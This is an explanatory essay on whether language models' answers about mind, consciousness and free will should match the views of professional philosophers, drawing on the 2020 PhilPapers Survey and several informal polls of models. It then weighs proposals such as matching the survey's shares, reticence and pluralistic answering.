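# Should language models' views on metaphysics match those of professional philosophers?

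## What philosophers believe about mind and free will, and how it was measured

Metaphysics is the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what it is fundamentally like. Two of its oldest disputes are whether the mind is physical and whether people act freely. Philosophers have not settled either dispute. People can now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, both questions, and most models will pick an answer.

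When the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked their profession in 2020 whether the mind is physical, 51.9% favoured the view that it is, 32.1% favoured the view that it isn't, and most of the rest took neither side. A language model that has to choose might say that it leans towards yes, since damage to the brain reliably damages thought and memory, and then add that nobody has explained why brain activity feels like anything. Plenty of philosophers would say the same. But asking ten philosophers would probably reveal the disagreement within the profession, while asking ten models will reveal much less of it.

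If models should answer differently, there are three proposals for how. The first is *matching*, where models' answers follow the distribution of philosophers' views, giving about half the weight to the view that the mind is physical and about a third to the view that it isn't. The second is *reticence*, where a model explains the positions without stating a view of its own. The third is *independent reasoning*, where a model weighs the arguments and states its conclusion, even if most philosophers disagree.

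Stating the matching proposal precisely requires figures on what philosophers think. The other two proposals need them less, though calling a question "open" is also a rough claim about expert opinion. The figures come from the PhilPapers Survey, which Bourget and Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in 2020. Respondents chose between one-word labels, which this section explains first.

### The rival views

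Physicalism is the view that everything, minds included, is physical or wholly depends on the physical. Because dependence is enough, a physicalist need not claim that headaches or courts of law appear in physics textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) explains this dependence with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, so two such pictures can't differ in symmetry without differing in their dots. Physicalists think that minds depend on the physical world in roughly the way the symmetry depends on the dots. More exactly, physicalism is true of our world only if any possible world physically identical to ours would be identical to it in every other respect too.

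That condition is probably too weak to fully define physicalism. A philosopher could hold that the physical facts guarantee the mental facts but that the two are quite different in nature, and would then meet the condition without being a physicalist. Still, the condition explains why the zombie thought experiment, which recurs in this literature, matters. A philosophical "zombie" is an atom-for-atom physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. If zombies are possible, a physical copy of our world could lack something that ours has, and physicalism is false.

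Dualism is the view that consciousness is not physical. Substance dualists think that a person has a non-physical part, such as a soul. Property dualists think that only physical things exist, but that some of them, such as human beings, have non-physical mental properties. On both views, a complete physical description of someone with a toothache would not include the pain.

Physicalists disagree about what pain is. According to the identity theory, it is a certain kind of brain process, much as water is H₂O. The usual objection is that octopuses seem able to feel pain too, though their nervous systems are built very differently. Functionalists avoid this objection by defining a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. On their view, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that in turn causes flinching, distress and a wish for it to stop. Anything with a state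 that plays this role is in pain, whether it is a human, an octopus or, in principle, a machine with silicon chips. Eliminativists take the most drastic position, that consciousness as we ordinarily conceive of it does not exist, so a request to explain it rests on a mistake.

Panpsychists believe that consciousness, or a simple form of it, exists throughout matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* explains that a panpsychist need not think a rock has a mind, only that the rock's fundamental parts have some extremely basic kind of experience. The view is appealing because it avoids both dualism's two separate realms and the need to explain how experience arises from ingredients that have none. But it raises a new problem, known as the combination problem, of how countless tiny experiences add up to one person's.

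Idealism is the view that reality is fundamentally mental. In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers defines it by taking the definition of physicalism and replacing "physical" with "mental". On the familiar version, associated with the 18th-century philosopher George Berkeley, a table consists in how it appears, and there is no table behind the appearances. Chalmers calls this anti-realist idealism. A *realist* idealist thinks that the table exists whether or not anyone looks, and that its inner nature is mental.

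Suppose that events before a woman's birth, together with the laws of nature, settled that she would order tea in a café. Compatibilists hold that she could still have ordered it of her own free will, as long as the order came from her own wishes and thinking, without compulsion. They need not believe that earlier events do settle everything. Libertarians hold that she was free only if she could have ordered coffee with the whole past exactly as it was, and that people sometimes have this power. (The survey asked about political libertarianism, which is unrelated, in a separate question.) Others conclude that nobody has free will. Some of them reason that a choice that earlier events did not settle would be a matter of luck, and that luck is no better than compulsion.

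What Chalmers calls the "easy" problems of consciousness are to explain how the brain sorts information, controls behaviour or reports on its own states. Solving them may take a century of neuroscience, but we know what sort of explanation would work. The "hard problem" is to explain why experience accompanies any of this activity.

### The 2020 survey

Bourget and Chalmers direct PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. Their 2009 survey had 30 questions and covered 931 philosophers at 99 departments. In October and November 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers to take another survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Of those invited, 6,112 held regular posts in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States. The other 1,573 worked elsewhere and had published in English.

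The new survey had 100 multiple-choice questions, which appear in full in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*. Everyone received 40 main questions. Each of the 60 additional questions, which were often more specialised, went to a random sixth of the respondents. Everyone therefore answered at least 50 questions, and 925 people chose to continue to 100. The questions on the mind and on free will were main questions. The more detailed question about consciousness and the one about the hard problem were additional, so they drew about 1,000 answers each, most of them from people who had chosen to answer more questions than they were assigned.

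Respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" each answer, and the headline percentages add the two together, so a committed physicalist counts the same as someone who finds physicalism slightly more likely than not. Respondents could also endorse more than one answer, write in an alternative, say they were undecided, or object to the question. The percentages leave out anyone who skipped a question or was not familiar enough with the issue. The figures below come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

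| Question | Accept or lean toward | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%; non-physicalism 32.1% | 1,733 |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2%; libertarianism 18.8%; no free will 11.2% | 1,758 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%; dualism 22.0%; identity theory 13.3%; panpsychism 7.5%; eliminativism 4.5% | 1,020 |
| External world | Non-sceptical realism 79.5%; idealism 6.6%; scepticism 5.4% | 1,764 |
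| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62.4%; no 29.8% | 998 |
| Zombies | Conceivable but not possible 36.5%; possible 24.4%; inconceivable 16.4% | 1,610 |

Nothing here is a consensus except realism about the external world. The next largest majorities, for the existence of a hard problem (62.4%) and for compatibilism (59.2%), each come to about three in five. On consciousness no theory gets much beyond a third, and the leading one owes part of its lead to people who also endorsed something else: functionalism falls from 33.0% to 29.5% if one counts only those who chose it alone. (Physicalism barely moves, from 51.9% to 51.6%.)

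On free will, 13.5% of respondents picked none of the labels or more than one. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* puts nearly all of them in five groups: 4.6% of respondents were undecided, 2.6% preferred an alternative view, 2.5% found the question too unclear to answer, 2.2% accepted a combination of views, and 1.0% thought there was no fact of the matter. Strikingly few philosophers declined to take a side on a question their discipline has argued over for two thousand years. The survey mostly found philosophers disagreeing about free will, rather than being unsure what to think.

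### What the wording does to the numbers

Respondents saw no definitions and were to choose the most natural interpretation. PhilPapers defended this in the FAQ for the 2009 survey, whose 30 questions the 2020 survey reused, arguing that any explanation would be tendentious and would itself need explaining. This is reasonable for a survey of professionals, who know the vocabulary, but it makes some of the percentages depend heavily on which labels were offered together.

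The clearest case is idealism, a word that appears in just one of the hundred questions: "External world: idealism, skepticism, or non-skeptical realism?" Scepticism here is the view that we cannot know whether there is a world outside our minds, so the question is about whether the world is really there and whether we can know it. Berkeley's kind of idealist fits these options. A realist idealist, who thinks that the world is really there *and* fundamentally mental, could reasonably choose either idealism or non-skeptical realism.

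In a footnote about the 2009 survey, Chalmers concedes the point with a "mea culpa", but he doubts that better wording would have raised the share endorsing idealism much above 4.3%. Only 0.4% of respondents accepted more than one answer that year. The 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several answers, and 6.6% of respondents endorsed idealism, including 5.4% who endorsed nothing else on the list. The difference is about 21 people. Some of them may be realist idealists, but even if all of them were, Chalmers's guess would look about right.

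The larger problem is that the 6.6% for idealism is not directly comparable with dualism's 22.0%, because the two were not options in the same question. On the mind question, idealists could only choose "non-physicalism", alongside dualists and panpsychists. The consciousness question did not include idealism as an option. The survey therefore did not measure how idealism would fare as a theory of mind against dualism, functionalism and the other views.

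Panpsychism raises a different difficulty, because support for it varied between two questions. On the consciousness question, 77 people (7.5%) accepted it or leaned toward it. A separate question asked which groups have some conscious members, with options including adult humans (95.2%), cats (88.6%), flies (34.5%) and plants (7.2%). Only 22 people (2.0%) said yes to particles. If panpsychism means that the basic constituents of matter have experiences, at least two thirds of the 77 did not give the answer that view implies.

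Some of these panpsychists may hold a version of the view that makes no claim about particles. In the 19th century, Gustav Fechner and Josiah Royce thought that the world as a whole has a mind but its smallest parts do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this position, now called cosmopsychism, as a legitimate kind of panpsychism. It probably doesn't account for most of the gap, since the particle version is more common. Hesitation may explain more of it. When asked which things are conscious, 89.1% of respondents rejected particles and 2.0% accepted them, which leaves about 9%, or nearly a hundred people, who did neither. Someone who leans toward panpsychism as the least bad theory of consciousness may well hesitate to say that an electron is conscious. This group is large enough to include all the panpsychists who did not accept that particles are conscious.

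This result is awkward for matching. A model that gave panpsychism 7.5% and conscious particles 2.0% would match the survey on both, but a user who asked how the two fit together would deserve an explanation, and the survey doesn't contain one.

The short question about the mind also hides differences among respondents' views. Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021), a blog post on the results, estimates that about three quarters of the non-physicalists are dualists and a quarter are panpsychists. This estimate uses the ratio of 22.0% to 7.5% and assumes that panpsychists are non-physicalists. Most probably are, but Morton Prince, a physician and panpsychist active around 1900, regarded his own view as a form of materialism, and a respondent who thought the same would have ticked "physicalism".

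A good many philosophers almost certainly think both that the mind is physical and that explaining experience is a special kind of difficulty. The 62.4% who think there is a hard problem and the 51.9% who are physicalists add up to well over 100%, so the groups very likely overlap, even though fewer people answered the hard problem question. The most popular answer about zombies fits this picture. It was that they are conceivable but not possible, meaning that one can imagine a physical duplicate of a person without experience, but it could not exist. A study that treated belief in the hard problem as a sign of dualism would badly misjudge philosophers' views, and would make the same mistake about a model's.

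Many respondents complained about the answer options. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers agree that the options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and suggest that they should have made the buttons for combined and alternative answers more prominent.

### Whom the survey leaves out

"Professional philosophers" in these results means people with posts in philosophy departments who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English. The survey did not try to reach, for example, philosophers in Beijing who publish only in Chinese. Of the 1,785 who took part, 1,004 worked in the United States, 203 in the United Kingdom, and 12 each in Singapore and Hong Kong. Four in five (1,430) described themselves as analytic philosophers, the tradition dominant in English-speaking universities, which emphasizes clear definitions and explicit argument. Another 113 chose "continental",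 the usual label for the traditions descending from modern French and German philosophy.

The questions had an even stronger slant of the same kind. None came from non-Western or non-analytic traditions. Bourget and Chalmers looked for some, but found it too hard to find questions that at least half of the invited group would recognise and that would also work as multiple choice. Some respondents from other traditions told them the survey was alienating. Bourget and Chalmers call the criticism reasonable and accept that they could have relaxed the familiarity requirement.

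This probably matters a good deal for some of the figures on mind and free will. Idealism, for example, got only 6.6%, but Chalmers points to an enormous amount of idealism in Indian, Tibetan, British and German philosophy before the 20th century, and places the Hindu Advaita Vedanta and Buddhist Yogacara schools among those that tend towards a single cosmic mind. A survey of scholars who work in those traditions, with questions drawn from them, might return a very different number, though we can't tell from this survey how different. The figures describe English-language academic philosophy in 2020, so a model that matched them would be matching that community's opinions. Whether those opinions are good evidence about the mind is a separate question, which depends partly on who chose to respond and what the specialists think.

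### How a language model comes to give an answer

Philosophers who tick "physicalism" on a survey have usually been led to that answer by things like a seminar, an argument that seemed decisive, or perhaps a change of mind. A model's answer also has a history, but of a different kind.

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. Its developers gather a vast collection of books, web pages and other writing, then break it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the program assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After trillions of these steps, the program predicts very well, which it could not do without learning grammar, many facts and the usual course of familiar arguments. To continue a page of Descartes convincingly,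 for instance, it needs information about how a dualist argues.

A model at this stage has no consistent voice and continues whatever kind of text it is given. It will follow the first lines of a neuroscience textbook with more neuroscience, in which the mind is what the brain does, and the first lines of a sermon with talk of a soul. If it is given a question about whether the mind is physical, it may produce an essay, a forum argument or more exam questions, depending on what sort of document the question seems to belong to.

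Post-training turns a pretrained model into the assistant users talk to. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, on people's or other models' judgements of which replies are better, and often on written principles about how the assistant should behave. Afterwards, the model treats a question as something to answer and replies fairly consistently. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Models usually still choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

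It therefore helps to speak of a model's *stated leaning*, the answer it tends to give when asked for its view. If a researcher asks a model about the mind a hundred times, in varied wordings, and it picks physicalism ninety times, its stated leaning is physicalist, regardless of what is or isn't going on inside the model.

Having a belief involves more than stating a leaning. A person who believes that the mind is physical will normally give the same answer when the question is reworded, see that zombies must then be impossible, and want a reason before giving up the view. A model might pick physicalism in one conversation and accept that zombies are possible in the next, without any sign that the two answers conflict. People are inconsistent too, so a single lapse proves little, but the more often a model's answers conflict in this way, the less accurate it is to call them beliefs. Philosophers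 disagree about whether any language model has beliefs, but researchers can measure a model's stated leaning without settling that question.

A model asked to answer as Descartes will defend the soul, and the same model asked to answer as David Lewis will defend physicalism just as fluently. These imitations show what the model has absorbed about Descartes and Lewis, but not its stated leaning, which is the answer it gives when nobody has assigned it a role. The two are easy to confuse in practice. If a prompt presents the question as an item from a survey of philosophers, the model may predict what a philosopher would tick, and a prompt that supplies a respondent's age, country and speciality is a request for that kind of prediction. A researcher who wants the stated leaning has to ask for the model's own view and leave out the persona.

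## What language models answer to the same questions

Since 2022, at least five people or projects have asked language models for their own answers to the PhilPapers questions. (Other researchers have instead had models imitate individual philosophers.) The polls are informal, and all are much smaller and less careful than the survey of philosophers. But in each poll with figures on mind and free will, nearly all recent models choose physicalism, most choose compatibilism, and hardly any choose dualism or libertarianism.

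A model's choice may not reflect a settled view. A model that would normally describe both sides will usually pick one if the prompt requires an answer, and a small change in wording can change which side it picks.

### A test from 2022

The oldest of these polls, *What does AI believe in?*, dates from December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. A researcher working alone put the 30 questions of the 2009 survey to four OpenAI models, all now obsolete. The strongest was text-davinci-003, and the others were text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 and text-ada-001. The researcher listed the possible answers in the prompt and asked which was "more persuasive". The models sometimes replied that none was, so the researcher also asked which was "more rationally justified".

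text-davinci-003 gave no definite answer to 16 of the 30 questions when asked which view was more persuasive. When asked instead which was more rationally justified, it gave a definite answer to only four of those 16, including physicalism on the question about the mind. On free will, it answered compatibilism under both wordings. The weaker models' answers were more erratic. On the mind, text-ada-001 and text-curie-001 answered non-physicalism, and text-babbage-001's replies made no sense.

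The paper reports that text-davinci-003 matched philosophers on 16 of 30 questions, or 53%. That figure is generous, because the paper lists only ten questions on which the model picked the philosophers' favoured answer. The other six seem to be questions on which "other" was the philosophers' leading answer and the model did not name a more persuasive view. A looser count in the same paper reaches 90% by treating every non-answer as a match, so a model that refused all thirty questions would score 100%.

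When asked which view of "zombies" was more persuasive, text-davinci-003 answered that they are metaphysically possible, the view that counts against physicalism. The researcher thought the model had taken the word to mean the flesh-eating kind and added "philosophical" to the question. The model then answered that zombies are inconceivable, the opposite end of the scale. Philosophers most often give the middle answer. The researcher accepts that rewording other questions might change their answers too.

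### Where models agree and philosophers don't

By January 2025, language models would answer nearly all of these questions. That month, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong asked DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 how they would answer the main questions of the 2020 survey "if you had opinions on them". All five chose physicalism, compatibilism and the view that zombies are conceivable but not possible.

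All five models gave the most common answer among philosophers to each of these three questions, but most philosophers don't hold all three views together. Only 36.5% of philosophers gave the most common answer about zombies, so at most about that share can hold all three views, and the true share is probably a good deal lower.

The models gave different answers to some other metaphysical questions. GPT-4o answered that there is an objective present moment, while the other four answered that all times are equally real. Grok-2 answered that laws of nature govern what happens. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered that laws only describe regular patterns, even though philosophers in 2009 leaned toward the governing view. A tendency to follow the philosophical majority therefore can't fully explain the models' answers.

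Some of the one-line reasons the models gave fit their answers badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reason for physicalism was that consciousness, though mysterious, "ultimately emerges from physical processes". Many property dualists would agree. GPT-4o's reason for its answer on zombies expressed doubt that one could exist in our actual, physical world. Chalmers, a dualist, doubts it too, because he thinks the laws of nature in our world tie experience to brains. He and the physicalists disagree about whether a zombie could exist in some other possible world, with different laws.

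GPT-4o's answer about teleportation also fits poorly with its view of personal identity. The survey asks whether a person survives if a machine scans and destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. GPT-4o said no, because the new body is a replica. But it had chosen the psychological view, on which people survive as long as their memories and character continue, and the copy has both. One can hold both views by adding conditions about how the memories must be carried over, but GPT-4o added none. Claude, Gemini and Grok also took the psychological view and, more consistently, said that the person survives.

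David Freeborn, a professor at Northeastern University's London campus, also gave the 2020 survey to a variety of models, and studied more directly how much they agree with each other. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that most of them often agree on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised him because companies market some of the models, such as Claude and Grok, as ideologically different.

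Freeborn also found that the models favoured certain views, such as preferring veganism or vegetarianism to eating meat. They tended towards a cluster of views that he associates with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Models could agree with each other as much as these did and still give answers close to the most popular ones among philosophers. These models' answers were close to the philosophers' on mind and free will, but further away on some questions of ethics.

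Models don't agree this closely on every questionnaire. *Godless Hippies*, by the investor Tunguz, describes how *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey, which has compared moral and religious attitudes across about 100 countries since 1981. Most of the models landed in the half of the survey's map that represents individualism and self-expression, but they were surprisingly far apart within it. The survey places each respondent on a continuous scale built from many answers, so small differences show up. A choice between "physicalism" and "non-physicalism" hides such differences, so models may agree more on metaphysics partly because the options are coarse.

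*LLMs views on philosophy 2026*, a LessWrong post, reports an early 2026 poll of stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both of which now have successors. Each model took the survey five times at its default settings. In 90% of their answers, the models accepted that there is a hard problem of consciousness, compared with 62% of philosophers. The models seem to combine this view with physicalism, as many philosophers do, but more uniformly.

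The same poll found a larger gap on a more abstract question, whether disputes about what exists are deep. Deflationary realists think that questions such as whether numbers exist, or whether a table is anything more than its particles, have true answers, but fairly shallow ones that depend largely on how we use words like "exist". Philosophers who argue over these questions may instead think that they are investigating the structure of reality. *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* reports that 83% of models' answers favoured deflationary realism, compared with 28% of philosophers.

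### The largest poll

Qualia Garden, an online project, has polled the most models, up to 39. It usually takes five samples from each model but counts each model once. The table compares its results with philosophers' answers. "Other" covers everything not listed, and the last column gives the smaller of the two percentages.

| Question | Answer | Models | Philosophers | Smaller figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
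| Mind | Physicalism | 86% | 52% | 52 |
| | Non-physicalism | 8% | 32% | 8 |
| | Other | 5% | 16% | 5 |
| Free will | Compatibilism | 69% | 59% | 59 |
| | Libertarianism | 0% | 19% | 0 |
| | No free will | 26% | 11% | 11 |
| | Other | 5% | 11% | 5 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism | 84% | 32% | 32 |
| | Dualism | 3% | 21% | 3 |
| | Panpsychism | 8% | 7% | 7 |
| | Other | 5% | 40% | at most 5 |

(Qualia Garden's figures for philosophers on consciousness are up to a point lower than PhilPapers' own, which makes no difference to what follows.)

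Adding up the last column for a question gives the *overlap*, the share that the two sets of answers have in common. It would be 100% if models and philosophers answered in identical proportions, and 0% if they never gave the same answer. For mind the overlap is 52 + 8 + 5 = 65%. For free will it is 59 + 0 + 11 + 5 = 75%. For consciousness it is at most 47%, because the models and philosophers under "other" may have given different answers.

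The 65% overlap on mind is low. If every model chose physicalism, the overlap would still be 52%, because 52% of philosophers choose it. A random sample of 39 philosophers would typically score about 90%, falling short of 100% because a group that small rarely matches the whole profession exactly. The models' score on mind is therefore about a third of the way from the score for unanimous physicalism to the score for a random sample. On free will, where unanimous compatibilism would score 59%, the models are about halfway.

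Overlap also doesn't show which views are missing. The models are not especially uniform on free will, since about 27 of the 39 are compatibilists and ten deny free will altogether. But none accepted libertarianism or leaned toward it, while some 330 philosophers in the 2020 survey did. If each model's answer were a random draw from the philosophers' answers, the chance of getting no libertarians would be about one in three thousand.

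Panpsychism is probably the worst match in the table, although its figures, 8% of models and 7% of philosophers, are the closest. The poll has fewer than 40 models, so each accounts for between two and three percentage points. The 8% is therefore about three models, and the ones that Qualia Garden names are very small. The 3% for dualism is a single model whose answer is garbled text. If all three panpsychist models are small, excluding them and the garbled answer raises functionalism to about 94% and limits the overlap on consciousness to at most 38%.

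In the 2022 test, too, the weaker models were the ones that rejected physicalism. Philosophers who defend dualism or panpsychism have usually thought hard about the objections, but most of the models that give those answers in these polls are among the least able to follow an argument about them. If including weak models makes the combined answers look more like the profession's, those answers still don't represent the profession's reasons any better.

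The percentages also count every model equally, whether it is a tiny one that hardly anyone uses or one that answers millions of people a day, so they don't show what users are likely to hear. To estimate that, one would weight each model by its use. The percentages don't represent 39 independent opinions either, since one company may have trained several of the models on much the same data and with similar methods. It might be better to count developers instead of models for that purpose.

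The single vote can also exaggerate agreement. If each model's vote is the answer it gives most often in five samples, and every model chooses physicalism 70% of the time, about 84% of the models would count as physicalist, close to the figure that Qualia Garden reports. Models could therefore vary more from one conversation to the next than the table suggests. The early 2026 poll found a little variation of this kind. GPT-4o turned down immortality in four of five runs. Other answers never varied. For example, every model accepted in every run that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience.

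Five samples are too few to test whether a single model's answers follow the distribution of philosophers' views. A model that chose panpsychism 7.5% of the time, the same share as among philosophers, would still never choose it in about two-thirds of five-run samples. It would take dozens of runs, preferably with the question worded in different ways, to distinguish that model from one that never chooses panpsychism.

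### What the form of the question does

All these polls press the model to choose from a list. An example from ethics shows how much pressing for an answer changes the response. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked ten models in May 2026 which jobs are morally best. The question alone typically got what the post calls "a conventional hem and haw". When the prompt also said "People disagree, but pick an answer using your best judgment", the models gave definite answers that were strongly typical of effective altruism.

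The extra sentence telling models to pick seems to expose a tendency they already have, rather than create one. If they were picking at random, different models would pick different answers, but in *The AIs seem like EAs* they largely converged, as they do on physicalism. The tendency might still be quite shallow, such as a habit of choosing whichever view sounds most respectable. Agreement between models can't rule this out, because they might all have the same habit.

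A model might simply favour whichever option comes first, and the 2022 test offers slight evidence of this. *What does AI believe in?* reports answers in which text-babbage-001 chose the first option about two thirds of the time it gave a definite answer, although many of the questions had three or more options. PhilPapers lists physicalism first on the mind and compatibilism first on free will, so this habit would inflate the two results that stand out. It probably doesn't explain much of what newer models do. In January 2025 all five chose the second of three options on zombies, and the four big American models chose the last of three on the external world, non-sceptical realism. Still, shuffling the options is easy, and a poll that doesn't do it can't rule out this habit.

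The phrase "if you had opinions" is a sensible way to avoid the stock reply that an AI has no opinions, but it also makes the question hypothetical. A model might answer by predicting what an imagined thoughtful speaker with opinions would say, instead of stating its own leaning.

One can check for this by asking the same question in several ways and seeing which answers stay the same. Nobody has done so thoroughly for metaphysics, but the polls together provide a rough check because they used different wordings. Text-davinci-003 chose physicalism when asked which view is more rationally justified, and all five models in 2025 chose it when asked what they would think if they had opinions. Compatibilism was at least as consistent. These two leanings look fairly stable. The answer on zombies doesn't, at least in the older model, which gave a different answer when a single adjective in the question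 changed.

A model may choose the same view consistently and still have a good deal of doubt about it. Suppose a model weighs the arguments and gives physicalism a 55% chance of being true. If told to pick one view, it should pick physicalism every time, and so should every other model that weighs the arguments the same way. A poll would then show the models agreeing unanimously, even though each is nearly undecided. Philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey could express some doubt by choosing "lean toward" instead of "accept". To find out whether models are overconfident or only agree with each other more than philosophers do, a pollster would have to ask them how likely they think each view is.

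People who ask a chatbot philosophical questions seldom give it a list of options and tell it to choose one. Interviews with philosophers in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) suggest how the models of that time responded without those constraints. The philosophers complained that the models were bland and skirted questions. One called them "cowardly" for refusing to take firm positions and for echoing the user. Several said it was easy to get a model to contradict itself within one session, and one noted that trivial changes to a prompt seemed to change the response.

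These models seem unlike the ones in the surveys, which expressed firm views on the mind and free will, but both descriptions could be right. A model may have a stable leaning that appears only when someone insists on an answer. Freeborn argues that surveys like his are informative about the stances models express in the kind of conversation most users have with them. That holds for users who ask a model directly what it thinks. But a student who asks for help with an essay on dualism may never see the model's view. The leaning could still affect which objections the model raises first or which side gets the better examples, and a survey that records only labels can't detect that.

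## The case for matching the spread of philosophers' views

Suppose a developer learns that its model sides with physicalism nearly every time a user insists on an answer. About a third of philosophers reject physicalism, and nobody at the company knows anything about the mind that those philosophers don't. Matching the spread of philosophers' views lets the developer correct the model without deciding who is right, because the model's answers only have to follow the published figures for how many philosophers hold each view.

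The proposal is humble because it avoids taking sides where experts disagree. Philosophers have read the arguments about the mind, and 52% favour physicalism while 32% favour non-physicalism. Treating physicalism as more or less settled implies that the 32% have missed something. Perhaps they have, but a company would need a good reason to build that judgement into a product that millions of people consult.

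Outsiders can also check a matching model. The 2020 results are public, so a journalist could put the survey's questions to a model a few hundred times and compare the spread of its answers with the philosophers'. A model told to reason its way to the best view is much harder to check, because people who dislike its conclusion will tend to find fault with its reasoning too.

A public target limits the influence of the developer's own views. AI developers may well find functionalism more obvious than philosophers do, since it allows that a machine could have a mind. They could reward functionalist answers in post-training without meaning to promote the view. If the company had publicly committed to matching the survey's 33% support for functionalism, somebody would probably notice if the model drifted from it.

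No model in the largest poll favoured libertarianism about free will, a minority view among philosophers. A student who discusses philosophy mainly with chatbots might conclude that the view had died out. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a study of uniformity in models' output, people who rely on AI systems for information are increasingly unlikely to encounter perspectives outside the narrow set those systems promote. The study also grants that uniformity can be an improvement, for example when it comes from greater accuracy. Matching is therefore most attractive where experts remain divided, as they are on the mind and free will.

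Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) give another reason in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*: the usual training methods fit a model to the average preference of the people who judge its replies, and so treat their disagreement as noise. If that disagreement is information about an unsettled question, training discards it.

### Presenting the range and reproducing the shares

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic. When a user asks an open question, an Overton-pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request, so a user who asks for a dualist's reply gets a faithful one. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as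 a chosen population does.

The argument about minority views mostly supports presenting the range of philosophers' views, rather than reproducing their distribution. If two users ask whether the mind is physical, the Overton-pluralistic model gives both much the same summary of physicalism, dualism, panpsychism and other views. The distributional model's answers would reflect the profession well across a million users. But one user might get the answer that the mind is physical and another that it isn't, and neither would learn that philosophers disagree.

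Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for work in which a model stands in for a population, such as testing a questionnaire before paying people to answer it. They note that its randomness is undesirable when a developer needs tight control over a model's behavior.

Presenting the range is also difficult, because somebody must decide which answers are reasonable. On consciousness, 7.5% of philosophers favoured panpsychism and 4.5% favoured eliminativism. A 5% cut-off would drop eliminativism and a 4% cut-off would keep it, and there is no philosophical reason to prefer either number. If the model then gives each remaining view a paragraph, a reader could easily suppose that eliminativists are about as common as functionalists, who outnumber them seven to one. Sorensen and colleagues call this false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. *Overton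 Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training even a small model to present several perspectives, and developers can find the level of support for each in the PhilPapers Survey.

### Four versions of matching

"Models should match philosophers" could mean at least four things, and they lead to different replies when a user asks whether the mind is physical.

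The simplest rule is to always give the most popular answer, for example, that the mind is physical. Most of the models in the polls already do this, so adopting the rule would change little, and the models would still leave out the view of the 32% who disagree. The rule also gets stranger when a question has more options. Functionalism is the most popular view of consciousness, at 33.0%, so a model that follows the rule would assert a view that two thirds of respondents did not endorse.

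A second version sets the model's confidence equal to the vote share. Of the 84.0% of philosophers who chose a side on the mind, 61.8% chose physicalism (51.9 divided by 84.0), so the model would give physicalism about a 62% chance of being true. This is much closer to what people mean by humility, because the model gives an opinion but with a good deal of doubt.

Philosophers who vote the same way can differ greatly in how sure they are. If every philosopher thought physicalism 60% likely, all of them would lean toward it, and a model that matched the vote share would assign it a probability of 100%, although no philosopher was certain of it. Now suppose instead that the physicalists, with 61.8% of the vote, are each 60% confident, while the non-physicalists are each 95% confident that physicalism is false. Average confidence in physicalism is then only 39% (0.618 × 0.60 plus 0.382 × 0.05),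 even though most of them favor it. The survey's distinction between "accept" and "lean toward" would allow a rough correction, but even a corrected figure is a good guide to the truth only if philosophers' opinions are good evidence about the mind.

The third version is to answer at random in proportion to the shares, which is distributional pluralism applied to philosophy. The model would say "physical" in 61.8% of conversations and "not physical" in the other 38.2%, leaving aside the philosophers who took neither side. Suppose, generously, that 61.8% really is the chance that physicalism is true. The chance that the model says "physical" and is right is 0.618 × 0.618, or 38.2%. The chance that it says "not physical" and is right is 0.382 × 0.382, or 14.6%. Together these make 52.8%. A model that always gave the majority answer would have a 61.8% chance of being right. (It is a coincidence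 that 0.618 squared is also 0.382.)

A model that answers at random in proportion to the experts' views loses some accuracy, as with the nine points here, unless the experts are unanimous or split exactly in half. Its probability of being right is a weighted average of the two shares, and an average can't exceed the larger share.

Matching the spread makes the model less accurate, but it lets users as a group hear different views. A defender might compare this to a good philosophy department, which hires people who disagree rather than having everyone teach the majority view, and whose students are better off for it. But those students know that their lecturers disagree and can easily hear the other side, while a chatbot's user gets one answer with no sign that the next person may get the opposite one. Two users who asked about the mind would get conflicting answers 47% of the time. A single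 user who asked on two different days would get conflicting answers just as often, which would make the model look unreliable.

In the fourth version, the model reports the share of philosophers who hold each view. It would state that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, 52% favoured the view that the mind is physical and 32% the view that it isn't. This statement is true whoever is right about the mind. Anyone can check it, and every user who asks learns that the minority exists and how large it is. But the user doesn't learn why anyone holds either view, or what the model itself thinks. If the model adds the arguments, this version becomes the remedy for false balance that Sorensen and colleagues propose. It is then much like reticence, except that a reticent model need not give numbers.

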